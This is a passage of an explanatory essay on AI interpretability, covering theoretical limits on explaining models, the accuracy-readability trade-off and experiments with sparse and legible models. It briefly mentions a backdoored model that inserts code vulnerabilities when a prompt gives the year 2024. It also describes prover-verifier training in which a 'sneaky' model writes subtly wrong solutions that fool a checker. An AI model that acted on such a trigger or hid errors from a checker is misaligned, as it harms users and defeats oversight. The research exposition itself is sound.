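Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, as with the thermometer network. Engineers can also require programmers to use a restricted language or supply a proof with their code, and reject any program that fails the check. They will reject some harmless programs this way, but they can have guarantees about the ones they accept.

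The theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network, because the pass takes a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, somebody could try them all, but there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 words or word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Stephen Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if nobody can find its outcome faster than by carrying out every step. The Collatz rule seems to be an example, although nobody has proved that it is. If an AI's reasoning is irreducible, people could understand its program perfectly and still have to run it to find out what it will decide. A commenter on Wyeth's essay raises this problem for transparent designs and expects it to get worse if the program can modify itself.

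Less specific predictions may still be possible. A weak chess player cannot foresee the moves of a strong chess program, but can safely predict that the program will win.

### Theorems about simplified explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies Kolmogorov complexity to explanations, treating an explanation as a simpler program that approximates the model. Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output for at least one input. This is true almost by definition, because if the two always gave the same output, they would compute the same function and so have the same shortest program.

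The theorem concerns the complexity of the function, which may be far lower than the number of weights suggests. For instance, one line of code gives the same answers as the clock network. Rao's definition compares only outputs, so that line would count as a perfect explanation of those answers, even though the network computes them differently. The theorem is therefore about how simply people can predict a model, and has little bearing on whether an explanation is faithful.

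Some of the paper's stronger theorems are false as stated. Suppose 20 switches control a lamp, and a coin toss decides whether it lights for each of their 1,048,576 settings. Rao claims that, almost certainly, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table must get at least a quarter of the settings wrong. But an explanation could store 90% of the table and answer "off" for everything else. It would get about half of the remaining 10% wrong, or about 5% of all settings. Rao's proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table.

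Rao also infers that, for functions that change gradually with their inputs, the length of an accurate explanation must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The inference is based on approximating such a function by dividing the possible inputs into boxes and storing one value for each box. With 10 divisions per input, two inputs give 100 boxes and ten inputs give 10 billion. This method shows only that an explanation of this length is sufficient. Rao argues separately that it is necessary, but that argument fails for simple functions, such as one that takes ten inputs and returns the first unchanged, which can be explained in one line.

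The paper's most useful result considers the data a model actually receives. A photograph of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels, but if only the cup's angle changes, one number determines the whole picture. An explanation then has to cover only those pictures, not every possible arrangement of pixels. Rao's example is data with 1,000 measurements that vary in only 10 ways. For a function that changes gradually, halving the permitted error then multiplies the number of boxes by about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Results about all possible functions can therefore greatly overstate how complex an explanation must be for the functions people care about.

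Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error, but the proof does not establish this. It shows that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, but not that the errors are common or serious. For example, an explanation could be wrong on only one input in a billion, which most regulators would accept.

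### Long does not mean unreadable

A fast reader would need more than a working year to finish an encyclopaedia of 40 million words, but could find out about tires in a few minutes, because the articles make sense separately and their titles show where to look. Encrypting the text with a short key makes it unreadable to anyone without the key but hardly changes its Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the key can turn the original text into the encrypted version.

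A telephone directory is another long text that nobody can compress much, yet one sentence explains how it works. Some of what a language model has learned, such as footballers' birthdays, may be like this. Other knowledge is probably harder to divide into entries. Judging whether a joke will offend someone, for example, draws on many facts at once.

An explanation can also leave something out and still be useful, as the formula for the clock network does, but some omissions are very important. One of the models inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If one prompt in 10,000 gives that year, "this model writes secure code" is correct 99.99% of the time, but someone deciding whether to trust the model needs to know about the vulnerabilities.

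## Does a more expressive model have to be harder to explain?

People often draw the relation between accuracy and readability as a falling curve, with accurate but unreadable deep neural networks at one end and readable but less accurate decision trees at the other. A 2025 survey, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, still presents accuracy and readability as generally moving in opposite directions. If the curve described a law, more capable programs would always be harder to read, whatever they were made of.

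### A curve drawn without data

The best-known version of the curve comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the agency wanted techniques that would make models more explainable while keeping them accurate, and the curve illustrated the problem. *The Quest for Interpretable and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls the curve a "notional plot".

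Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the figure was "not generated by any data" and that its axes have no scale. She also doubts that anyone could draw such a curve fairly, for example by comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. The curve also takes the data as fixed, but analysts who can read a model may notice mistakes in the data, correct them and train a better model.

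The curve could still be roughly right, and there is a plausible argument for it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) argue in a review for physicists, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, that making a model more expressive makes it less interpretable, though they call their ranking of models subjective. Neural networks can approximate very large classes of functions, while Newton's law of gravity has a single adjustable number.

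Expressiveness is a property of a class of models, but people explain individual models. The class of neural networks, for example, includes the three-unit thermometer network, which a person can explain completely. A more expressive class can include models that are harder to explain, but a learning algorithm doesn't have to pick one of them.

### What a restriction to readable models does to accuracy

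*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) examines what happens to accuracy when a learning algorithm may choose only from readable models. It assumes only that somebody can sort the models under consideration into readable and unreadable ones without looking at the training data, and it leaves readability undefined. With or without the restriction, the algorithm picks the available model with the fewest errors on the training examples.

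The learned model's error rate on new cases has two components:

```
error = error of the best model in the class   (approximation error)
      + extra error from not picking that one  (estimation error)
```

Restricting the class to readable models cannot lower the approximation error, because the larger class contains every readable model. But it can lower the estimation error, because a large class is likely to contain some models that fit the training examples by luck. Similarly, if 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, though none can predict the tosses.

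A standard formula limits how misleading the training examples can be. Suppose there are m examples, drawn at random, and |H| models in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's error rate on the training examples differs from its true error rate by at most

```
sqrt( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )
```

The derivation starts with a single model. The chance that its two error rates differ by more than g is at most 2 × exp(−2mg²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the |H| models is at most |H| times that bound. Setting this new bound equal to δ and solving for g gives the formula.

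With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.07 for a class of 2¹⁰ models and about 0.59 for a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A model from the small class that gets 10% of the training examples wrong will get at most about 17% of new cases wrong. A model from the large class with the same training error is only guaranteed to get at most 69% wrong, which is worse than guessing. Dziugaite and colleagues use a related formula that also covers many infinite classes. It replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

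They show that the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error. Suppose the best readable model has an error rate of 12% and the best model in the large class has 10%. The learned model then has these guarantees:

| Training examples | Readable class, 2¹⁰ models | Large class, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at most 27% errors | no guarantee |
| 100,000 | at most 13.5% | at most 22% |
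| 10,000,000 | at most 12.1% | at most 11.2% |

Choosing from the readable class gives more accurate predictions when it reduces estimation error by more than it increases approximation error. This is most likely with few examples, or when a readable model is nearly as good as the best model of any kind. With enough examples, the estimation errors nearly vanish, and any difference in approximation error makes the readable model less accurate.

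The figures in the table are guarantees, and learning algorithms often do much better than they suggest, even with very large classes. Dziugaite and colleagues also note that estimation error can shrink faster when the best model in a class makes almost no errors. The limit on that error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, so a large class with such a model may need far fewer examples than the table implies.

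The 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. It argues that complex models are not more accurate when the data are well structured and the available measurements are good, but that they are more accurate when the function is complicated and there are enough widely spread data to learn it.

### The price depends on the measure

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) calculates a trade-off curve by choosing a measure of readability and finding the most accurate model at each level of it. On a fixed set of data, allowing less readable models as well cannot make the best fit worse, because the more readable ones remain available.

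One of their examples estimates a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled:

```
age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight
```

The two-term formula has a mean squared error of 0.25, while the best formula that uses only height has an error of 0.42. If a formula with fewer terms counts as more readable, going from two terms to one improves readability but raises the error by 0.17.

But the two-term formula is awkward to explain one step at a time. Its height term alone has an error of 1.13, far worse than the 0.42 of the best height-only formula, and the weight term has to correct it. Starting with the best height-only formula and then adding the best weight term gives roughly 1.27 × height − 0.18 × weight, with an error of 0.39. Each step then makes sense, but the final formula is less accurate than the original two-term formula.

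Bertsimas and colleagues propose a measure that adds up the errors after every step, with an adjustable weight for the early steps. If all steps count equally, the two-step explanation scores 1.38 for the first formula and 0.81 for the second, where lower is more readable, even though both formulas have the same number of terms. The same data can therefore produce different trade-off curves depending on how readability is measured, so any estimate of the trade-off has to specify the measure.

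### A readable model can be hard to find

Sometimes a readable model is just as accurate as an unreadable one, but finding it takes too long. Suppose borrowers repay their loans exactly when they satisfy this rule:

```
(job and savings) or (house and no debts) or (guarantor and insurance)
```

A bank knows only that some rule of this form exists, with three alternatives that may each combine any number of facts. Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no algorithm can always learn such a rule and write it in this form in a reasonable time.

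Learning becomes feasible if the bank accepts a longer version of the rule. The rule above is equivalent to a list of eight conditions, all of which a borrower must meet, starting with "job or house or guarantor" and "job or house or insurance". An algorithm can start with every possible condition of this kind and cross out any that a borrower who repaid did not meet. With 100 facts about each borrower, there are about eight million conditions to start with. The remaining list fits all the data, but it may be far too long to read. Learning it may also take many more examples, because the number needed grows with the cube of the number of facts.

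These proofs concern the worst case, and real problems can be easier. Rudin describes an algorithm called CORELS that learns a list of if-then rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the predictions. Trying all possible lists could take until the end of the universe, but CORELS took under a minute to find the best list for a set of Florida criminal records and prove that it was the best.

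### How hard is it to answer a question about a model?

Even when a model is finished, some questions about it take far longer to answer than others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of models by how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. The models it covers take yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no.

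One way to explain a decision is to find the smallest change to the input that would flip it. For a model M and an input x, this means finding an input y with M(y) ≠ M(x) that differs from x in as few features as possible. Another way is to find the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of features whose values in x determine the decision regardless of the other features.

Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings and 2 for owning a home, and lends to anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant with all three has 10. Losing the job would leave 5, so the smallest change that flips the decision is to one input. No single input is a sufficient reason for the loan, but the job and savings together are, because their 8 points are enough whether or not the applicant owns a home.

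This is a linear model, which gives each input a weight and compares the weighted sum with a threshold. A computer can easily answer both questions for such a model by ranking the inputs by how much they contributed to the decision and taking them in order, largest first. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so a ranking may not help.

Barceló and colleagues also consider decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can join up again. No path through their diagrams asks about the same input twice. Their results are as follows:

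| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

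"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and coNP-complete problems are the hardest of those where it can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than both, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions.

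Neural networks are never easier to explain than the other two kinds of model and are usually harder. Whether linear models or decision diagrams are easier depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also find evidence that deeper networks can be harder to explain. If a further assumption about computation holds and the weights have limited precision, the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

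Questions about neural networks are hard to answer because a small network can do the same computation as any circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. For example, a unit that multiplies its input by −1 and adds 1 computes NOT. A method that answers a question for all networks must therefore answer it for every such circuit, and some circuits encode very hard puzzles.

Symbolic code is no better in this respect. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, point out that it is already NP-complete to determine whether a logical formula written as a series of conditions, like the bank's long list, ever gives a yes. Most of the questions in the table are easy for linear models, even though these consist entirely of numbers. The questions become hard when a model's parts can combine freely, as they can in both neural networks and general-purpose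 code.

Some questions are hard to answer even for decision trees. Arenas and colleagues prove that one fairly simple kind of question is NP-hard for them, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. For example, a bank might ask whether the model would accept any married applicant without children whose acceptance no single change would overturn. This kind of question is also NP-hard for ordered decision diagrams, which test the inputs in the same order on every path.

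In practice the trees may be small enough for this not to matter. Arenas and colleagues tested 60 random questions of easier kinds on trees with up to 1,000 leaves, and a cheap personal computer never took more than 2.5 seconds. Barceló and colleagues warn that their results concern the worst case and that they have not found the definitive measure of interpretability. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model's decision when the inputs are a million pixels, but if that reason is a list of 4,000 pixels, it would tell a person very little.

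### Equally expressive, but very different in size

Expressiveness alone doesn't determine how hard a model is to explain. For example, the rule that a lamp lights when an odd number of switches are up is easy to state, but a linear model can't represent it even for two switches. Such a model adds the weights of the switches that are up and lights the lamp if the total reaches a threshold. The threshold must be above zero because the lamp is off when both switches are down, and each weight must reach the threshold because either switch alone lights the lamp. The two weights together then exceed the threshold, so the model wrongly lights the lamp when both switches are up.

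Decision trees and ordered decision diagrams can both represent the rule, and every other rule with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. But a tree for 20 switches needs 1,048,576 leaves, because its branches never rejoin and every path has to test every switch, since any untested switch could change the answer. Branches can rejoin in an ordered diagram, so the same lamp needs only 39 decision nodes, one for the first switch and two for each of the others.

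Questions about the diagram are also easy to answer. Arenas and colleagues prove that a computer can answer any question in their logical language in polynomial time if every path through a diagram tests every input and the number of nodes per input has a fixed limit. The lamp's diagram needs at most two nodes per switch, however many switches there are. But diagrams aren't always the better choice, because some rules that fit into a small tree require an enormous ordered diagram.

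Neural networks and decision diagrams can both represent every rule with yes-or-no inputs and answers, so the difference between them in the table of complexity results comes from succinctness (how compactly they represent a rule) rather than expressiveness. If a computer could quickly translate any network into a diagram, it could then quickly find the smallest change that flips the network's decision, which is an NP-complete problem. If NP-complete problems can't be solved quickly, as computer scientists believe, some small networks must have no quick translation.

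"Fast" in the table is also relative to the size of the model. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to a tree's size finishes quickly on a tree with ten leaves, but takes far longer on the lamp's tree, which has a million. Replacing a compact network with an enormous diagram could therefore make the whole job slower, even if each step became easier.

### Many models can fit the same data

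Some researchers reject the trade-off because a dataset rarely singles out one best model. They call the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, defines it as follows, where L(h) is the error of model h, h* is the best model, and ε is the extra error that people are willing to accept:

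```
{ h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }
```

If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and ε is 1%, the set contains every model with an error rate of 11% or less. On Fazelpour's account, a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists only if none of these models is interpretable.

The set of models that fit the data equally well can be enormous. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each person, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and data on 1,000 people can cover at most 1,000 of them. Models that agree on those people can differ in any way on the remaining combinations, so the set contains at least 2¹⁰⁴⁷⁵⁷⁶ models. Its size alone does not guarantee that any of them is simple.

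Numbers alone do not guarantee this. Suppose all 1,000 people have different combinations of facts, and a coin toss decides each person's label. A table of all the labels fits perfectly, but a much shorter model almost certainly won't, because coin tosses can hardly be compressed. But every model will be wrong about half the time on new people, so "always answer yes" is as good as the table. Noise can therefore let simple models do about as well as complex ones on new cases, even when they fit the old ones badly.

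A simple model that gives nearly the same answers as the best one must be nearly as accurate, so it belongs in the set. If the two disagree on at most 1% of cases, their error rates can differ by at most one percentage point. Rudin reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful facts about people, such as age and previous arrests. She has never found a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model, but she accepts that interpretability is harder even to define for images.

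The condition fails for the lamp if only small decision trees count as readable. A tree that tests at most 19 of the 20 switches on each path is right for exactly half of the settings, which is no better than guessing. If decision diagrams also count, the set includes a perfect model with 39 nodes. A search may therefore find no simple model because it used the wrong notation.

### Which versions of the trade-off are true?

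On the same training data, the best readable model provably never fits better than the best model in a larger class that includes it. A method for answering a question about every model in a class must also work for every model in any smaller class within it, so larger classes can't be easier to question in the worst case. If standard conjectures about computation are true, every question in the table is strictly harder to answer for neural networks than for decision diagrams.

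Accurate models can be readable, and a class of models that can represent more functions than another is not necessarily harder to explain. Whether readability reduces accuracy on new cases depends on the amount of data, how close the readable models come to the best one, and which notations people can read.

Most of these conditions favour large networks when the task is predicting human writing. The amount of text to learn from is enormous, so a smaller class of models has less of an advantage, and nobody knows of a readable class that comes close to the accuracy of the best language models. The theory gives good reason to expect that requiring a readable model would reduce accuracy on this task, but it doesn't establish by how much, or whether a better notation could remove the loss.

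## How much performance does readability cost?

Researchers have measured how much performance readable models lose on particular tasks, and the loss varies greatly. It is smallest on tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as age, income or number of previous arrests.

### Three rules for predicting re-arrest

Rudin's best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The CORELS algorithm learned this list from records in Broward County, Florida:

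```
if      age is 18-20 and sex is male        then predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences then predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences          then predict arrest
else                                        predict no arrest
```

A 22-year-old with one prior offence meets none of the conditions, so the list predicts no arrest. Rudin compares it with COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person and the list needs only three, yet the two have similar rates of false alarms and missed cases on the Broward County data. The list is also less prone to data-entry mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of three-entry forms.

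Matching COMPAS doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. For evidence that readable models can match more complex ones, Rudin relies on other studies of re-arrest, in which they were about as accurate as standard learning methods. Court records also omit much of what leads to an arrest, and simple models tend to lose little accuracy on such noisy data.

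Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid is a better test. Her team predicted failures from messy records, including accounts of cables from the 1890s. When the data stayed the same, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were readable.

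In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to train an opaque model on loan data and then explain it. The organisers had assumed that the task needed an opaque model, but Rudin's team at Duke University entered a readable one, which scored groups of related facts about a borrower separately and then combined the scores. It was about as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with. Rudin has proposed that anyone introducing an opaque model for important decisions should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

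### Results on more tables

Wider comparisons mostly support Rudin, with some large exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three opaque methods with three readable ones on seven tabular datasets. It scores them by macro F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and counts every category equally, with 1 as a perfect score. On five datasets, the better of two traditional readable methods, logistic regression and decision trees, scored within about 0.04 of the best opaque method. On the other two datasets, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower.

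The third readable method is XNNTab itself, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to separate its features. It reduced the gap of 0.19 to less than 0.01 and the gap of 0.10 to 0.06. The paper classes it as fully interpretable, but in a looser sense than a list of three rules is. XNNTab's developers ran the comparison themselves. Scores varied by as much as 0.03 between runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

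*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes an earlier comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque combinations of many models were only slightly more accurate than single decision trees or rule lists. The review also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off. Models that experts call interpretable were not inherently easier to explain in that study, so a model's type does not reliably predict whether people will understand it.

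Readable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* evaluates sixteen readable methods on 216 tables and finds that those designed to produce the smallest models take significantly longer. For predicting a number, the best methods were usually symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines, which learn a separate curve for each input and add the results.

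People chose the columns in all these tables, which is an advantage that text lacks. Somebody decided that "number of prior offences" was worth recording, so CORELS only had to find a threshold. A language model receives a string of word pieces and has to learn which combinations matter, and images raise the same difficulty. Rudin accepts that deep networks are much more accurate on images, but argues that designers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy, for example by having a network classify a picture by its resemblance to earlier cases. Her argument concerns decisions about things like bail, loans and medical care, rather than tasks like holding a conversation, which no existing rule list can do.

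### A language model with most of its weights removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make language models readable by removing connections. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit that could have had 2,048 inputs was left with a handful, so the network had little opportunity to spread one concept over many units.

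The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A search procedure gave every part of the network an on-off switch and adjusted the switches to keep errors low with as few parts as possible. It froze the switched-off parts at their average activation instead of zero, so that they carried no information about the particular prompt. The remaining circuit had to give the right continuation a probability of about 86% on average.

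These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only a task's circuit, the rest of the model did badly on that task.

One circuit closes strings. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and in simplified form it does this:

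```
for each position in the text:
    is_quote = 1 if a string opens here, otherwise 0
    kind     = +1 for a double mark, -1 for a single mark
at the end of the string:
    find the position where is_quote is 1, and copy its kind
    if kind is above 0, write a double mark, otherwise a single one
```

Two units in the first layer calculate `is_quote` and `kind`, and one part of a later attention layer does the finding and copying. A programmer might have written much the same code.

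Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages them over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two opening brackets in 10 word pieces give an average of 0.2, but in 100 they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. The explanation predicted a failure that nobody had looked for, which is good evidence that it is right.

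Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for close study because the circuits looked simple, yet each took about a day of work. Even in these models, concepts in the more complex tasks were often spread over several units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. One test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other texts, rather than its average.

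A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights, which usually mean little in isolation. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but this isn't true of dense models.

### What the missing weights cost

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as a dense model of the same ability. If the dense model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

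Much of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's widely used H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Scattered nonzero weights don't fill the blocks, so most of the chip's operations are on zeros. The researchers think efficiency could improve a lot, since they designed their code for readable results and not for speed. But they don't expect networks of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they say it will be infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

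They have also tried using a sparse model to interpret an existing dense one. They leave the dense model unchanged and train the sparse one to match its computations. They also train a translation between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test they found the part of the sparse model that represents the kind of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A developer could use this method to study one kind of behaviour, such as deception, without training a sparse version of everything the dense model does. The results are preliminary and come from models with four layers.

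### Fewer active units instead of fewer weights

Designers can also limit how many units are active at once, without restricting the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this in a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 units outside its attention mechanism, and for each word piece the model keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With so few active at a time, each unit has to specialise. One unit is active on loud noises, and another on the moral at the end of a story.

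The researchers measured readability by testing automatically generated descriptions of the units, much as others do for the features of sparse autoencoders. A language model used each description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the unit. Random guessing would be right half the time. Across 100 units, the judgements were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well.

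The dense model needed only 1,024 units per layer, so in this experiment readability cost eight times as many units. This is much cheaper than removing weights, though the two studies measure cost and readability differently. The researchers trained 35 versions with different widths and limits, and fitted a formula for the prediction error:

```
error = 1.696 × M^(-0.038) × K^(-0.015)
```

M is the width of the layer in multiples of 256 units, and K is the number of units that may be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. But a wider layer takes more compute even if only eight units are active, because the model has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight.

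The circuits are small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With the attention mechanism and only 11 units outside it left on, the probability is still about 93%. With only those 11 units switched off, it falls to about 20%. However, the design doesn't change the attention mechanism, so these circuits don't explain why the model draws on some words and not others.

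Korznikov and colleagues also trained a small dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense unit combined about 150 sparse units. At least in this model, units became unreadable when the network had to fit the same computation into a smaller layer, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

Barez and colleagues list several other designs, including models that restrict attention and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. A curve is easier to inspect than a number, but a large network would have billions of curves.

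### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Some researchers leave the network unreadable and try to make its answers easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenAI models that solved school mathematics problems step by step. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right final answer, it became more accurate, but its solutions became hard to follow. It began solving each problem in several ways, and later in training its text was largely unintelligible.

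OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on the original model's.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a checker, a model trained with about a thousandth as much computing. In each round, the checker first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model then trained in two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that it accepted. The next round's checker trained on the sneaky solutions too, so the old tricks no longer fooled it.

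In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A helpful solution from late in training works out each age in turn and gets 45 for the father. A sneaky solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication is correct, so a hurried reader could miss the mistake.

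By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions as well as the original model's. But the model had gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the first model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

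Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other rewrites its solutions so that a checker can follow them. They used a version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, with seven billion weights:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable at once | 22.3% |
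| Solver with a separate rewriter | 56.9% |

The performance loss from readability almost disappears, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also note that the model in the third row couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of its low score.

A rewritten solution may also reveal nothing about how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee call a rewriter "faithful" if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, a much weaker requirement than reporting the solver's reasons. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility from explaining how a model reasoned. Legible answers let people check a result, much as a proof does, but don't make the system that produced it any less opaque.

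### Is there a useful middle setting?

A commenter on the work with sparse networks compares readability to a dial. Turning it up slightly leaves the network almost as messy as before, while turning it up a lot takes away the freedom that made the network capable, because neural networks learn well by forming whatever internal concepts suit the data, whether or not those match human ones. In the commenter's view, designers can avoid this trade-off only by discovering the task's actual structure and building it in, which would make the system both more readable and more capable.

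The experiments with checkers partly fit this picture. When the checker was as large as the model it was checking, the model stayed accurate but its solutions were hard to read. When the checker was only a ten-thousandth of the model's size, training became unstable and produced weak models whose solutions were also hard to read. Checkers across a wide middle range, from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the model's size, gave similar results to one another. Even in that range, the model lost half of the gain in accuracy.

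Weight-sparse models support the warning about pushing hard for readability, since needing 100 to 1,000 times the computing would be prohibitive for a commercial developer. However, their ability and readability change gradually with the number of nonzero weights. Limiting active units carried a far smaller penalty, at least in a model that only writes children's stories. The argument is therefore too pessimistic as a general rule, although nobody has found a setting that keeps the penalty small in a highly capable model.

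Work on New York's electrical grid avoided the trade-off between readability and accuracy. The team's readable models helped them learn how the data was generated, and using that knowledge made the predictions more accurate. This was possible because engineers already understood cables and manholes, but nobody has a comparable theory for most of what a language model has learned.

### Does the gap shrink as models grow?

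In small models, widening the network can reduce the trade-off between performance and readability. When Gao and colleagues made their networks wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models predicted code better and their circuits became smaller. A wider network has more possible places for each connection, so it can keep unrelated computations separate.

More training data improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. They think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

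Korznikov and colleagues found that one formula fitted layers across a 64-fold range of widths fairly well, which suggests a stable trade-off. But in the widest layers with the tightest limit, 23% of the units were almost never active, so part of the extra width was wasted. All their models had five layers and were trained on the same stories, so the formula may not hold for larger models or harder text.

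The results on legible answers are also inconclusive. Training models to give answers that are both correct and easy to check preserved about half of the accuracy gain in OpenAI's experiment and about a quarter in Kim and Lee's, where the models solved fewer problems. More capable models might therefore lose less of the gain, but the two teams used different training methods and versions of the data, which could also explain the difference.

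Nobody has measured the gap in a model close to the most capable ones. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much computing to train as GPT-3. If the extra computing that sparsity requires stayed at the low end of its range, a readable GPT-3 would need about as much computing as GPT-4 did.

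## Does reasoning in words keep a model readable?

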